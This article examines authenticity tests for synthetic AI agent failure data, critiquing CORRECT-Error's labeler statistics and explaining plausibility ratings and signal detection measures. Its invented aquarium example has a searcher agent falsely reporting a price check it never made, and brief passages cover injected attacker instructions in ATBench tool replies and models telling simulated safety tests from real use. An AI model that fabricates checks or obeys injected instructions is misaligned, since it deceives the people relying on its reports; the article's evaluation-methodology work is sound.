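# Can human labelers tell synthetic agent errors from genuine ones? How authenticity tests for generated failure data work and where they mislead

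## Why agent failures are generated, and what an authenticity test is meant to prove

In an authenticity test for synthetic agent failures, people read logs of AI systems failing at tasks and try to tell which failures arose on their own and which researchers produced on purpose. If the readers do no better than chance, the researchers usually conclude that their synthetic failures are realistic, and sometimes that others can use them in place of genuine ones. These tests come from the study of why AI agents fail, a young field that needs far more failures with known causes than people have labeled by hand.

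### Agents, trajectories and decisive errors

In this field, an agent is a program built around a large language model that works on a task in a loop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes the loop as observation, reasoning, action and reflection. The model takes in information, decides what to do, does it through a tool such as a web browser, and uses the result in its next decision. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles divide a task and pass messages to one another. A trajectory is the full log of a run, with its messages, actions, tool calls and results in order. A run fails when it ends in the wrong outcome, such as a false answer or code that does not work.

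In an invented example, a user asks a team of three agents what two adults and a seven-year-old will pay to enter an aquarium on Saturday.

1. The planner asks the searcher for the Saturday prices.
2. The searcher opens the aquarium's price page, which lists $20 per adult and $12 per child on weekdays, and $26 and $15 at weekends.
3. The searcher reports $20 and $12.
4. The calculator adds 20 + 20 + 12 and reports $52.
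5. The planner asks the searcher to double-check the prices.
6. The searcher replies that the prices are confirmed, without reopening the page.
7. The planner answers $52. The right answer is $67.

Researchers call step 3, where the run went wrong, the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let R(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let τₖ be the same trajectory with step k replaced by a correct step. The decisive error is the smallest k in the set D(τ) = {k : R(τ) = 0 and R(τₖ) = 1}.

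In the aquarium run, the set contains steps 3, 6 and 7. A real check at step 6 would have exposed the weekday prices, and at step 7 the planner could simply have given the right answer. Step 4 is not in the set, because the sum is correct for the prices the calculator received. Taking the minimum gives step 3. The definition depends on how the run would have gone with the step corrected, which someone labeling from the log alone has to imagine.

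Both of the searcher's mistakes are common types. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter failed runs, attributes 11% of cases to misread or dropped observations and 26% to fabrication, which includes reporting a check the agent never made. The largest class, at 42%, is wrong decisions by agents that had enough information.

### Why labeled failures are scarce

Failed agent runs are common. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which failure rates of multi-agent systems reached 41% to 86.7% on representative benchmarks. But there are few failed runs in which someone has reliably marked the decisive error.

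*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard collection of failed trajectories, along with the task of automatically finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Who&When has 184 trajectories from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the trajectories, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

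Three experts in AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, the expert recorded which agent was at fault, at which step and why, and noted any doubt. The three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and reviewed one another's labels. The work took 84.3 hours in total (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours per expert), or about 27 minutes per log. Much of the time was spent checking things outside the log. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on the web, the expert had to visit the pages to learn whether the agent had overlooked the fact or the pages lacked it.

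Later papers report these figures differently. Yu and colleagues say Who&When took over 30 expert hours to annotate, with disagreement above 50%. Thirty hours is roughly what one annotator spent, so the total was nearly three times that. Disagreement was also lower than they report. The annotators marked between 16.7% and 26.3% of their labels as uncertain, and when they voted on each other's uncertain labels, they disagreed in 9.1% to 50.0% of cases, depending on who was judging whom. Fifty percent is therefore the highest rate between two annotators on the hardest items, and nobody measured a rate close to that across the whole dataset.

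Still, experts do disagree about decisive errors, even in more careful projects. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators labeled failures independently before any discussion. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) had three people annotate each of 536 failures and a fourth settle the final label. All three had fully matched that label in only 34.89% of cases, and none of them had in 18.66%. This standard was strict, because each label combined several categories with an exact location and a match had to cover all of it.

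*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls the task of locating the decisive error "inherently ambiguous". In the aquarium run, for example, suppose the planner had asked for "the ticket prices" without mentioning Saturday. Even with more time to read the run, one annotator might blame the planner for a vague request at step 1, while another might blame the searcher, which had seen the user's question, for picking the wrong row at step 3.

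Getting several opinions on each run also takes a lot of time. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each annotated the same 289 runs, which took them roughly 346 hours in total. Each expert spent about 31 minutes per run on the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes on the shorter ones, which averaged 8.

*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a deadlock. Language models are poor at finding decisive errors, and training on a large labeled dataset might improve them, but people would have to label that dataset by hand. The other resources it cited were an analysis of just over 150 tasks and a set of 148 traces, both as small as Who&When. Collections have since grown, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that a successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,000 failed trajectories.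 Reading that many by hand at the original pace of 27 minutes each would take about 5,500 hours.

Generating failures could avoid the work of labeling them by hand, because a researcher who plants an error already knows where it is, or at least where they put it.

### How researchers make a failure

A genuine failure is a failed trajectory that arose when a system attempted a task and nobody had planted an error. In a synthetic failure, someone planted the error, prompted an agent to commit it, or had a model write it. Each of these three main methods could leave a trace that a careful reader or a program might use to recognize the failure as synthetic.

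Yu and colleagues built CORRECT-Error, a dataset of over 2,000 trajectories, by altering one step of successful runs. They pair each successful trajectory with the most similar failure that humans have labeled. A language model then plans where a comparable mistake would fit in the successful run, and OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrites the message at that point. They prompt it to keep the agent's style and format and to ensure that the final answer is wrong. For the aquarium task, the method would start from a run in which the searcher reported $26 and $15 and change those figures to $20 and $12.

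The altered step may no longer fit the steps around it. If the later steps stay as they were, the calculator receives 20 and 12 but adds 26 + 26 + 15. Rerunning the later steps removes that contradiction, but the edit can still clash with what the agent did just before. An experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) produces this clash, though it was designed to study how agents cope with bad results, not to fool readers. The experiment intercepts an agent's first tool call after the model has written it and changes one argument before the tool runs, for instance from London to Manchester. The agent gets the result for Manchester and carries on. Anyone who reads the agent's request next to the result will see a question about London and an answer about Manchester.

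The steps around a planted mistake may also be a subtler sign that it is synthetic. They are competent because the system had originally solved the task. Genuine failures come from attempts where the system did not succeed, and some of them may look muddled well before the decisive error.

**Instructing an agent to err.** Experimenters can also prompt the agent to make a mistake instead of editing the text of a run. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) pick a step at random and restart the system there with a prompt that describes a type of error. If the run then fails, they label the chosen step as the decisive error. They made 1,200 failed trajectories for each of four combinations of a mathematics dataset and a multi-agent design. Kong and colleagues used both instructed errors and directly corrupted responses in a set of 9,533.

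Everything after the planted error is then the system's real reaction to it, which avoids the contradictions that editing can cause. The message containing the error is easier to recognize as synthetic, because a model instructed to skip a check may skip it conspicuously or repeat some of the instruction's wording. The error's position can also reveal that it was planted. Decisive errors in Who&When fall mostly in the early part of a run, whereas a random draw spreads them evenly. Feng and colleagues noticed the skew and drew subsets of their synthetic data with the errors concentrated in the first, middle or last third of the run. A reader can detect an even spread only by counting across many trajectories.

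The same holds for the kinds of error that researchers choose to plant. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the cause of faults in data pipelines, compares 258 synthetic cases with 60 agent runs on ten real incidents. The synthetic and real cases had no fault types in common, even though any single synthetic fault might have looked natural. Nearly every real incident was a logic error that raised no alarm, while the synthetic faults were structural and often easy to notice.

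Zhu and colleagues start with a failure their system produced on a training task. They give a language model the question, the correct answer and the team of agents, and prompt it to write a whole new failed run with a different line of reasoning and a different root cause. The model names the faulty step and the responsible agent as it writes. They generated 17 runs for each of 92 tasks for one training set (1,564 in total) and 14 runs for each of 186 tasks for another (2,604 in total).

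A single model writes this kind of log, so the planner, the searcher and the calculator may all sound alike. If the model also writes the tool results, the aquarium's price page is invented, and probably tidier than a real web page. The model also has the right answer available while it writes the wrong one. And 17 versions of one task may resemble each other more than 17 separate failures would.

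### The inference from a score near 50%

An authenticity test checks whether people can find such traces. Experimenters mix genuine and synthetic trajectories, hide where each one came from, and ask labelers to say which is which. Each answer is called a source judgment. If half the trajectories are synthetic, a labeler who guesses will be right about half the time, so experimenters take a score near 50% as a sign that the generator left no traces for the labelers to find.

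Much then gets built on that score. Yu and colleagues, whose labelers' answers came out near 50%, go in the space of a few paragraphs from "near-random classification performance" to errors that are "effectively indistinguishable from real-world failures". From there they go on to a "strong foundation" for developing and evaluating error-recognition methods, that is, for building and grading detectors, the programs that look for the decisive error in a failed trajectory. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

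1. Labelers scored near 50%.
2. So they could not tell the synthetic failures from the genuine ones.
3. So no relevant difference exists in the items.
4. So the dataset matches genuine failures.
5. So the dataset can replace genuine failures for training and testing detectors.

Other researchers already use such data. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used 3,400 instances to train its system to attribute failures, and 1,230 of those instances came from CORRECT-Error.

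Each step of the argument is about something different and needs its own support. The argument starts with a count of the labelers' answers, then moves to what the labelers were able to do, what the trajectories contain, and what the collection as a whole consists of. It ends with what a detector can learn from that collection or what a test on it can measure.

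## A labeling study of synthetic agent failures: CORRECT-Error

For CORRECT-Error, Yu and colleagues published the prompts that produced the failures and the results of the authenticity test, so outsiders can check much of their reasoning. They report a score near 50%. But the figures in their text are inconsistent, and judging by the numbers in their charts, the labelers seem to have called almost everything genuine.

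### How GPT-5 plants an error

In the first stage, Yu and colleagues collected successful runs from a variant they built of Magentic-One, the five-agent system used to produce part of Who&When. They ran it with OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-5 series on tasks from seven datasets. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and WikiMQA contain questions that require combining facts from several documents. ARC and MMLU-Pro contain exam-style questions, Math500 covers mathematics, and GAIA covers general tasks such as web research. The finished dataset has about 2,260 trajectories, 12.3 times as many as Who&When, and producing it took over 3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

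The second stage matches each successful run with an annotated failure by comparing the tasks' goals and how the agents interact. The closest match for a successful aquarium run might be a failure in which a browsing agent read a train fare from the wrong row of a table.

The model that plans the error receives both logs and the agent, step and reason that the annotators recorded for the failure. It also receives a written guide to recognizing that type of error. The model has to choose where to place the error and work out how it would affect everything that follows. Yu and colleagues' detector uses similar guides, so their synthetic errors may suit it better than genuine errors would.

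In the third stage, GPT-5 rewrites the chosen message. It is first prompted to consider why the agent would naturally make such a mistake, and is given a checklist with items such as "Believable to the agent?"

Yu and colleagues write that this "guarantees consistency in linguistic and behavioral style" because GPT-5 also generated the original run. Elsewhere, though, they divide the dataset into trajectories synthesized by GPT-4o-mini and by GPT-5-nano, both smaller models than GPT-5. If those models produced the original runs, GPT-5 wrote one message in each log and a smaller model wrote the rest.

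It is less clear what happens after the edited step. The planning prompt covers effects on all later steps, but the rewriting prompt covers only a single message. In a side experiment on whether models notice planted errors, Yu and colleagues separate errors that changed the final answer from errors that did not, which suggests that the agents kept working after the edit, at least in that experiment. A run that still reaches the right answer is not a failure, and Yu and colleagues do not explain whether they excluded such runs from the dataset and the labeling study.

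### The test and the reported score

Four expert labelers worked independently and spent over 120 hours on the study. Each read an equal mix of synthetic and human-annotated failures, "without being informed of their origin". This wording doesn't make clear whether the labelers knew that half the trajectories were synthetic. Yu and colleagues also don't report how they selected the trajectories, how they phrased the question, or how many trajectories the labelers read.

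According to the paper, the labelers judged 47.1% of the synthetic trajectories to be genuine and correctly identified 42.3% of the genuine ones. The only other answer was "synthetic", so the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Source of the trajectory | Called genuine | Called synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Synthetic | 47.1% | 52.9% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of genuine items and the share of synthetic items that labelers identified correctly. Here it is (42.3% + 52.9%) / 2 = 47.6%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

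On these figures, the labelers called synthetic runs genuine more often than they did genuine runs. A gap of 4.8 points could easily be chance if the study covered only about a hundred trajectories. In a much larger study, it could mean that the labelers noticed a difference but misread it, for example by taking the messier logs for fakes. A score well below 50% would also count against the generator, because labelers who are consistently wrong can still tell the two kinds apart.

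### Agreement figures that do not fit

Yu and colleagues also report that 94.4% of the synthetic trajectories fooled at least two labelers and 52.9% fooled all of them. If every labeler saw every trajectory, these figures are inconsistent with 47.1%.

If four labelers judge each synthetic trajectory, every 100 trajectories produce 400 answers. All four labelers judge 52.9 of the trajectories genuine, which gives 52.9 × 4 = 211.6 "genuine" answers. At least two labelers, but not all, judge another 94.4 − 52.9 = 41.5 genuine, which adds at least 83. The total is at least 294.6 out of 400, or about 74%. With five labelers, the same calculation gives at least 347.5 out of 500, or about 70%.

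The calculation needs both versions because the paper is inconsistent about the number of labelers. The description of the study gives four, but the sentence on agreement gives five ("at least two out of five labelers"). An appendix chart that sorts trajectories by how many labelers called them genuine allows for only three.

| Labelers who called the trajectory genuine | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
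| None | 1.0% |
| One | 3.8% |
| Two | 42.3% |
| Three | 52.9% |

The unanimous group is the 52.9% at the bottom of the chart, so each trajectory in it had three labelers. The chart gives the whole distribution, so we can calculate the share of "genuine" answers directly instead of using a lower bound. It is (3.8 × 1 + 42.3 × 2 + 52.9 × 3) / 300, or 82%. The share of trajectories that at least two labelers called genuine is 95.2%, a little above the 94.4% in the text.

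One possible innocent explanation is that four labelers took part in one round and three in another, with different trajectories. But experts would then have accepted 47% of the synthetic failures in one round and about 82% in the other, a large difference for the same kind of material. The confusion matrix suggests a simpler explanation.

### What the confusion matrix contains

A confusion matrix is a table that compares each item's true source with the answer it received. Yu and colleagues' matrix contains the numbers 42.3, 47.1, 1.9 and 8.7, which add up to 100, as they would if each were a share of all the answers. If 42.3% were instead the share of genuine trajectories that labelers recognized, the matrix would also have to contain 57.7%, the remainder of that group, and 52.9% for the same reason, but neither number appears.

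On that reading, 42.3% of all answers were "genuine" for a genuine trajectory and 47.1% were "genuine" for a synthetic one, for a total of 89.4%. But the text implies that the labelers called only half as many trajectories genuine, 44.7%. This mistake is easy to make because software for drawing these matrices can express the cells either way.

The smallest total that produces all four percentages after rounding is 104, so the likely counts are 44, 49, 2 and 9. The agreement chart fits the same total, with 1, 4, 44 and 55 trajectories. If three labelers each judged 104 trajectories, 120 hours comes to about 23 minutes per judgment, close to the 27 minutes it took to annotate a log for Who&When. The 94.4% figure does not fit a total of 104, because 98 out of 104 is 94.2% and 99 is 95.2%.

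The result depends on whether each number counts genuine or synthetic trajectories. Judging from the text, labelers must have called 44 genuine trajectories and 49 synthetic ones genuine. Yu and colleagues do not discuss the 2 and the 9, the trajectories that labelers called synthetic.

| Reading of the matrix | Genuine trajectories recognized | Synthetic trajectories recognized | Balanced accuracy |
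|---|---|---|---|
| Separate percentages for each source, as in the text | 42.3% | 52.9% | 47.6% |
| Labelers called 9 genuine and 2 synthetic trajectories synthetic | 44 of 53 (83.0%) | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 43.5% |
| Labelers called 2 genuine and 9 synthetic trajectories synthetic | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 9 of 58 (15.5%) | 55.6% |

The correction that gives 53 genuine and 51 synthetic trajectories is the more likely of the two, because it is close to the equal mix that the labelers supposedly received. It would mean that labelers were wrong nine of the eleven times they suspected a fake, whereas if the 2 and the 9 are swapped, they were right nine times. The two corrections support opposite conclusions about whether the synthetic failures had recognizable traces, and both conclusions rest on only eleven answers.

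All three balanced accuracies are fairly close to 50%, so the description of the labelers as near-random still holds after the correction, but for a different reason. In the version in the text, the labelers used both answers freely and were wrong about half the time, whereas in the corrected version they nearly always answered "genuine". A labeler who gave that answer every time, without reading any logs, would score exactly 50% by getting all the genuine trajectories right and all the synthetic ones wrong.

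The labelers accepted between 84% and 96% of the synthetic failures as genuine, which could make the corrected figures look even better for the generator, but they accepted genuine failures at much the same rate. Perhaps the synthetic failures were so good that careful readers found nothing to object to. Or perhaps the labelers answered "genuine" by default unless they saw strong evidence otherwise, which would be sensible if nobody had told them to expect fakes in half the cases. Balanced accuracy cannot separate these explanations, whereas sensitivity (d′) measures how well labelers tell the sources apart, separately from any tendency to favor one answer.

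The same doubt applies to the "strong inter-annotator agreement" that Yu and colleagues cite as further support. If three annotators each label most trajectories "genuine," they will often agree by chance. Checking whether they agree more often than that requires a statistic such as kappa.

Some discrepancies remain after the correction. If the matrix and the agreement chart described the same answers, the share of "genuine" answers would match, but it is 89% in one and 82% in the other. Counting only the majority answer for each trajectory doesn't resolve the mismatch, because that would give 95%. The two would be compatible if the matrix recorded a single labeler's answers, or if the chart covered only synthetic trajectories and the matrix a different selection.

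The figure 42.3% also appears in both the matrix and the chart, with different meanings. In the text's version of the results, the share of trajectories that fooled everyone, 52.9%, equals the share of synthetic trajectories that labelers correctly identified (100% minus 47.1%). With totals this small, these matches could be chance, or someone could have copied a number into the wrong place.

### The missing counts and the claims built on the score

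The four raw counts, split by the trajectory's source and the labeler's answer, would be enough to calculate the balanced accuracy. A list of every labeler's answer to every trajectory would resolve nearly all the other questions, including how many labelers there were and whether one was better at spotting fakes than the others. The instructions would also help show what the labelers knew about the mix of genuine and synthetic trajectories.

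Yu and colleagues promise a detailed analysis in an appendix, "including confusion matrices and agreement statistics". The appendix repeats the 94.4% and the 52.9% and adds the chart. Their paper links to a public code repository, where the answers might be. There seems to be no published correction or reply on this point.

An earlier version of the paper had the same two agreement percentages in the same sentence, although Yu and colleagues changed other results in the revision. For example, the share of hand-built Who&When failures in which GPT-5 with their method came within one step of the error fell from 37.8% to 32.3%.

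The paper's abstract makes a firmer claim and gives none of these numbers. It says CORRECT-Error is "further validated through human evaluation". Yu and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the abstract on the conference website adds that the evaluation was meant "to ensure alignment with natural failure patterns". In the body of the paper, they say the benchmark "faithfully reflects the distribution of natural errors". That is a claim about which errors occur and how often across more than 2,000 trajectories, but the labelers only judged where individual trajectories came from.

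## Asking where a failure came from, and asking whether it looks plausible

Yu and colleagues asked their labelers where each trajectory came from. Some other researchers show people one item and ask how realistic it looks, while others put a synthetic item next to a genuine one and ask which is more likely to come up in practice. Papers use the word "realism" for all three, but a labeler can correctly choose the genuine item on one question and the synthetic item on another.

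### One pair of failures, three answers

Suppose the aquarium's price page also says that children under 100 centimeters enter free. Two failed runs both give the wrong answer of $52.

In the first run, where nobody planted an error, the searcher finds the correct weekend prices and then looks up the average height of a seven-year-old. The source gives 48 inches, but the searcher reports 48 centimeters, so the calculator charges nothing for the child (26 + 26 = 52). In the second run, a model planted an error on request, and the searcher reads the weekday prices instead of the weekend ones (20 + 20 + 12 = 52).

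A sensible labeler would rate the first run as less realistic, because a seven-year-old the size of a newborn looks absurd. They would probably also expect to see the second run more often, since misreading a table is a common mistake. Both judgments are about plausibility, meaning how likely an item seems to occur in practice. But the labeler might also correctly identify where each run came from, reasoning that someone trying to plant a believable error wouldn't make a seven-year-old 48 centimeters tall.

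This labeler can tell the genuine run from the synthetic one but still prefers the synthetic one. A labeler who takes "genuine" to mean "believable" would have the same preference but misidentify which run is genuine.

The experimenters also know the answer to the source question, so they can score the labelers. A plausibility rating has no correct answer to score against. The question of which failure is more likely has a correct answer in principle, but the experimenters would have to count how often each kind of failure occurs to find it.

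### ATBench's ratings have no baseline

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated trajectories for testing whether programs can recognize unsafe behavior by agents. A language model simulated the user, the agent and the tools. About half the trajectories contain unsafe behavior, such as paying an account whose holder's name does not match the supplier's.

Three computer science graduate students with research backgrounds in agent safety each rated the realism of 50 trajectories on a scale from 1 (clearly unrealistic) to 5 (realistic), with 3 meaning uncertain or mixed. The overall mean was 4.09. Tool definitions, most of which came from real software interfaces, scored highest at 4.15, and user requests scored lowest at 4.02.

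The students rated no genuine trajectories alongside these, so their average rating of 4.09 is hard to interpret. They might have given genuine trajectories 4.1, which would mean the synthetic ones match, or 4.8, which would mean there is a clear gap. They might even have given them 3.6, since genuine logs can be messy and confusing, and then the synthetic trajectories would look more realistic than real ones. The students' overall means were close (4.04, 4.06 and 4.16), but that only shows that they used the scale in similar ways. They differed more on individual aspects. One student gave the attacks and risks 3.86, the lowest score of the four aspects, while another gave them 4.30, tied for the highest.

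Li and colleagues point out that simulated users tend to put all the background and constraints into one request, whereas real users may write less or spread these details over several messages. A labeler could use this difference to identify the source. The students still rated the requests 4.02, presumably because a long, complete request is believable.

Two of the paper's shortened examples contain a more obvious clue. The tool's reply includes the attacker's text in a field named "_injected_instruction". If the full trajectories have this field too, anyone looking for fakes could identify them from it alone. Li and colleagues caution that the distribution of their trajectories "should not be treated as identical" to that of deployed agents' traces.

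*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) reports both a rating study and a source test of simulated customers who chat with a company's agent. In the rating study, two annotators used a three-point scale to rate how human the customers sounded, again without real customers for comparison. The description of the top score includes "indistinguishable from a real user", which mixes a judgment about source into the rating. In the source test, four graduate students read 300 conversations, 75 of them with real customers, and labeled the customer in each as "human", "bot" or "unsure".

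Both studies ranked the three simulators in the same order, so the two questions can produce the same ranking. But in the ratings for the same agent, the best and worst simulators were only 0.16 points apart, with standard deviations of more than half a point. In the source test, annotators were 18.7% more likely to mistake the best simulator for a human than they were the worst. That test also included real customers as a baseline.

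### Why 61.2% is not a better pass than 50%

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates software bugs instead of agent trajectories. It reverses 13,407 real bug fixes and trains a small language model on them to turn working code into broken code. In a second variant, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model writes the code.

Three software engineers, each with at least three years of experience, compared synthetic bugs with real ones in the same context. Each bug came with a user's issue report describing the problem. The engineers picked the bug they thought they would be more likely to encounter in real software development. The majority chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for the first variant and 61.2% for the second.

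If the synthetic bugs were just like the real ones, each kind would win about half the time, so a result of 61.2% is as far from equality as 38.8%. Chen and colleagues instead treat a higher percentage as greater realism. Measured against 50%, the closest match among the percentages they give in the text is 51.8%, from the best version of a rival method in which a language model reimplements existing code and sometimes gets it wrong.

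A generator can score above 50% by omitting odd bugs that occur in practice. Suppose 22% of real bugs are odd and the generator produces only ordinary ones. If the engineers choose the synthetic bug whenever the real one is odd and otherwise pick at random, they will choose the synthetic bug in 22% + (78% / 2) = 61% of the comparisons.

There is no direct evidence that this happened with SWE-at-Scale. Its bugs were more varied than those of a method that prompts a language model to insert them. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of its usable bugs were unique, compared with 62% for the prompted model. Another possible explanation is that a language model wrote the issue reports for the synthetic bugs, and the engineers may have found those reports more typical.

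Still, the synthetic bugs differ measurably from the real ones. The two synthetic variants change 18.8 and 18.5 lines of code on average, compared with 14.3 for the real bugs. They are also harder for AI systems to fix. GPT-5.4-mini solved 69.6% of the real tasks, but only 31.7% and 16.8% of the synthetic ones. Part of that gap may exist because the real fixes are public and were in the models' training data. But the engineers more often preferred the variant with the 16.8% solve rate, which is further from the real tasks in difficulty.

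Majority voting can make a preference look stronger than it is. If each of three judges independently chooses the synthetic bug with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.575, this gives 0.190 + 0.422 = 0.612. When p is near 0.5, the majority's probability is about 1.5 times as far from 0.5 as p is.

| Method | Majority chose the synthetic bug | Rate per judge, if judges are independent |
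|---|---|---|
| Best version of the rival rewriting method | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 61.2% | 57.5% |

But judges who look at the same pair are rarely independent. In the example with odd bugs, all three agree whenever the real bug is odd. Otherwise they guess, and the majority of three random guesses is still random. The majority would therefore choose the synthetic bug 61% of the time, the same as each judge alone.

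Chen and colleagues don't report the individual judges' rates or the number of pairs. Without the number of pairs, readers can't tell whether the reported rates differ significantly from 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, that would take about 280 pairs for 55.9% and about 80 pairs for 61.2%.

Other generators fall on the opposite side of a 50% win rate. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), annotators compared the activity of simulated and real shoppers. They preferred the real shoppers in 74% of comparisons with one simulator and 98% with another. The better simulator therefore won 26% of the time, 24 points from 50%, while SWE-at-Scale+ is 11 points from it.

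### Language models as judges

*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier comparison of this kind, with language models as the judges. GPT-4 had planted bugs in solutions to programming puzzles. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet then compared these with bugs of the same type from QuixBugs, a collection drawn from a programming challenge, and chose the one they judged more likely to occur in realistic scenarios. Each model made 420 comparisons. GPT-4 chose the synthetic bug 57.1% of the time and the QuixBugs one 42.6%, with a few ties. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 46.9%.

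Tian and colleagues conclude both that their bugs "do not exhibit significant differences" from real-world ones and that the bugs surpass QuixBugs in realism. These conclusions are inconsistent. If the comparisons were independent, a split as uneven as GPT-4's would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, and one as uneven as Claude's about one time in five. The evidence is weaker than these probabilities suggest, because each QuixBugs bug appeared in several comparisons. GPT-4 also favored the synthetic bugs more strongly than Claude did, and it was judging its own output.

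Researchers now use a similar method to check simulated safety tests of AI models. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) show a model one simulated transcript and one from real use, and ask it which is more realistic. They use the "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which the model picks the simulated transcript, to test whether the model can tell the two kinds apart. For four models, the rate was between 1% and 14% before the researchers improved the simulations.

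Rates this low show that the models detected a difference, since a consistent preference must come from something in the transcripts. A rate near 50% would be weaker evidence of whether they could identify the source, because a judge might identify the simulated transcript and still rate it as more lifelike.

Even 50% may be the wrong baseline. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a model judge compare ten real coding sessions with 30 other real sessions, and the ten won only 43% of the time. One reason may be that the researchers selected the two groups differently, and ten sessions is a small sample. When a model took over partway through the same ten sessions, the resulting sessions won 42% of the time. Scenarios that a model built from scratch won 29%. The continued sessions were therefore eight points below 50% but only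 one point below the real sessions they came from.

### What each question is good for

Asking labelers where a failure came from helps find traces that the generator left behind. These traces matter even when a failure looks plausible, because a detector trained on a mixture of genuine and synthetic failures could learn to recognize the traces instead of the errors.

Plausibility ratings are better for removing bad items and finding a generator's weak points. For DebugBench, three programmers inspected 180 cases and found that about 7% either did not resemble real debugging situations or gave the bug away. One unlikely bug was an undefined object named "undefined". Li and colleagues' ratings showed that user requests were the weakest part of ATBench. But a plausible trajectory can still have the wrong label, so the ratings cannot replace a check of label fidelity (whether the recorded error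 is the one the trajectory contains).

Side-by-side comparisons work well for ranking generators. In the shopping study, annotators preferred the better of two simulators in 92% of direct comparisons. When comparisons include genuine items, they also show whether the synthetic items look more or less typical than the genuine ones.

Researchers can ask about source and appearance in the same study if they keep the answers separate. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes a survey about software agents trained to behave like people. In the first stage, evaluators watched two clips, knowing that a human had produced at least one, and had to say which. In the second, they chose the clip that looked more human-like, which did not have to be a human's.

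## Accuracy, sensitivity and response bias

Researchers usually report the share of source judgments that labelers got right, but labelers who answer very differently can get the same share right. Suppose two labelers each receive 100 failed trajectories, half of them synthetic. The first flips a coin for each one and, on average, calls 25 of the genuine failures and 25 of the synthetic ones genuine, which gives an average score of 50%. The second answers "genuine" every time and also scores 50%.

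We can't learn anything about the generator from the coin flipper's score, because the answers didn't depend on the logs. The second labeler may have read every log closely and doubted many of the synthetic ones, but never enough to call one a fake. We therefore can't tell from a score of 50% whether the synthetic logs were noticeably different from the genuine ones.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

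Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute the measures for each. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer an impression that varies in strength, which here is how genuine a trajectory seems. Some genuine failures look staged and some synthetic ones look natural, so the impressions from the two sources overlap. The labeler sets a threshold, or criterion, and answers "genuine" whenever the impression exceeds it.

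Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of genuine trajectories that the labeler calls genuine. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of synthetic trajectories that the labeler calls genuine. The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity and the criterion are then:

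d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between a labeler's average impressions of synthetic and genuine errors. It is 0 if the labeler cannot tell them apart. The criterion (c) measures response bias. It is 0 for a labeler who favors neither answer, negative for one who leans toward "genuine" and positive for one who leans toward "synthetic".

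Suppose a labeler calls 99 of 100 genuine failures genuine, but also calls 93 of 100 synthetic ones genuine. Balanced accuracy is (99% + 7%) / 2 = 53%, which looks like guessing. But sensitivity (d′) is 2.33 − 1.48 = 0.85, and bias (c) is −1.90. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the labeler would have scored 66%.

This is a general problem with accuracy. Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias*, a teaching text from the University of Birmingham, illustrates it with invented figures for doctors and a machine looking for tumors in X-rays. The doctors correctly classify 80% of the X-rays with tumors and 80% of those without, while the machine correctly classifies 98% and 62%. Both average 80%, but sensitivity (d′) is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine's average would be higher if it didn't lean so strongly toward answering "tumor".

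For the coin flipper, d′ and c are both 0. The labeler who always answers "genuine" has H and F of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trajectories from each source. Both rates become 50.5/51, or 99.0%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33. The two labelers now differ in c, but a d′ of 0 doesn't show that the second one noticed nothing, because someone who always gives the same answer leaves no record of what they noticed.

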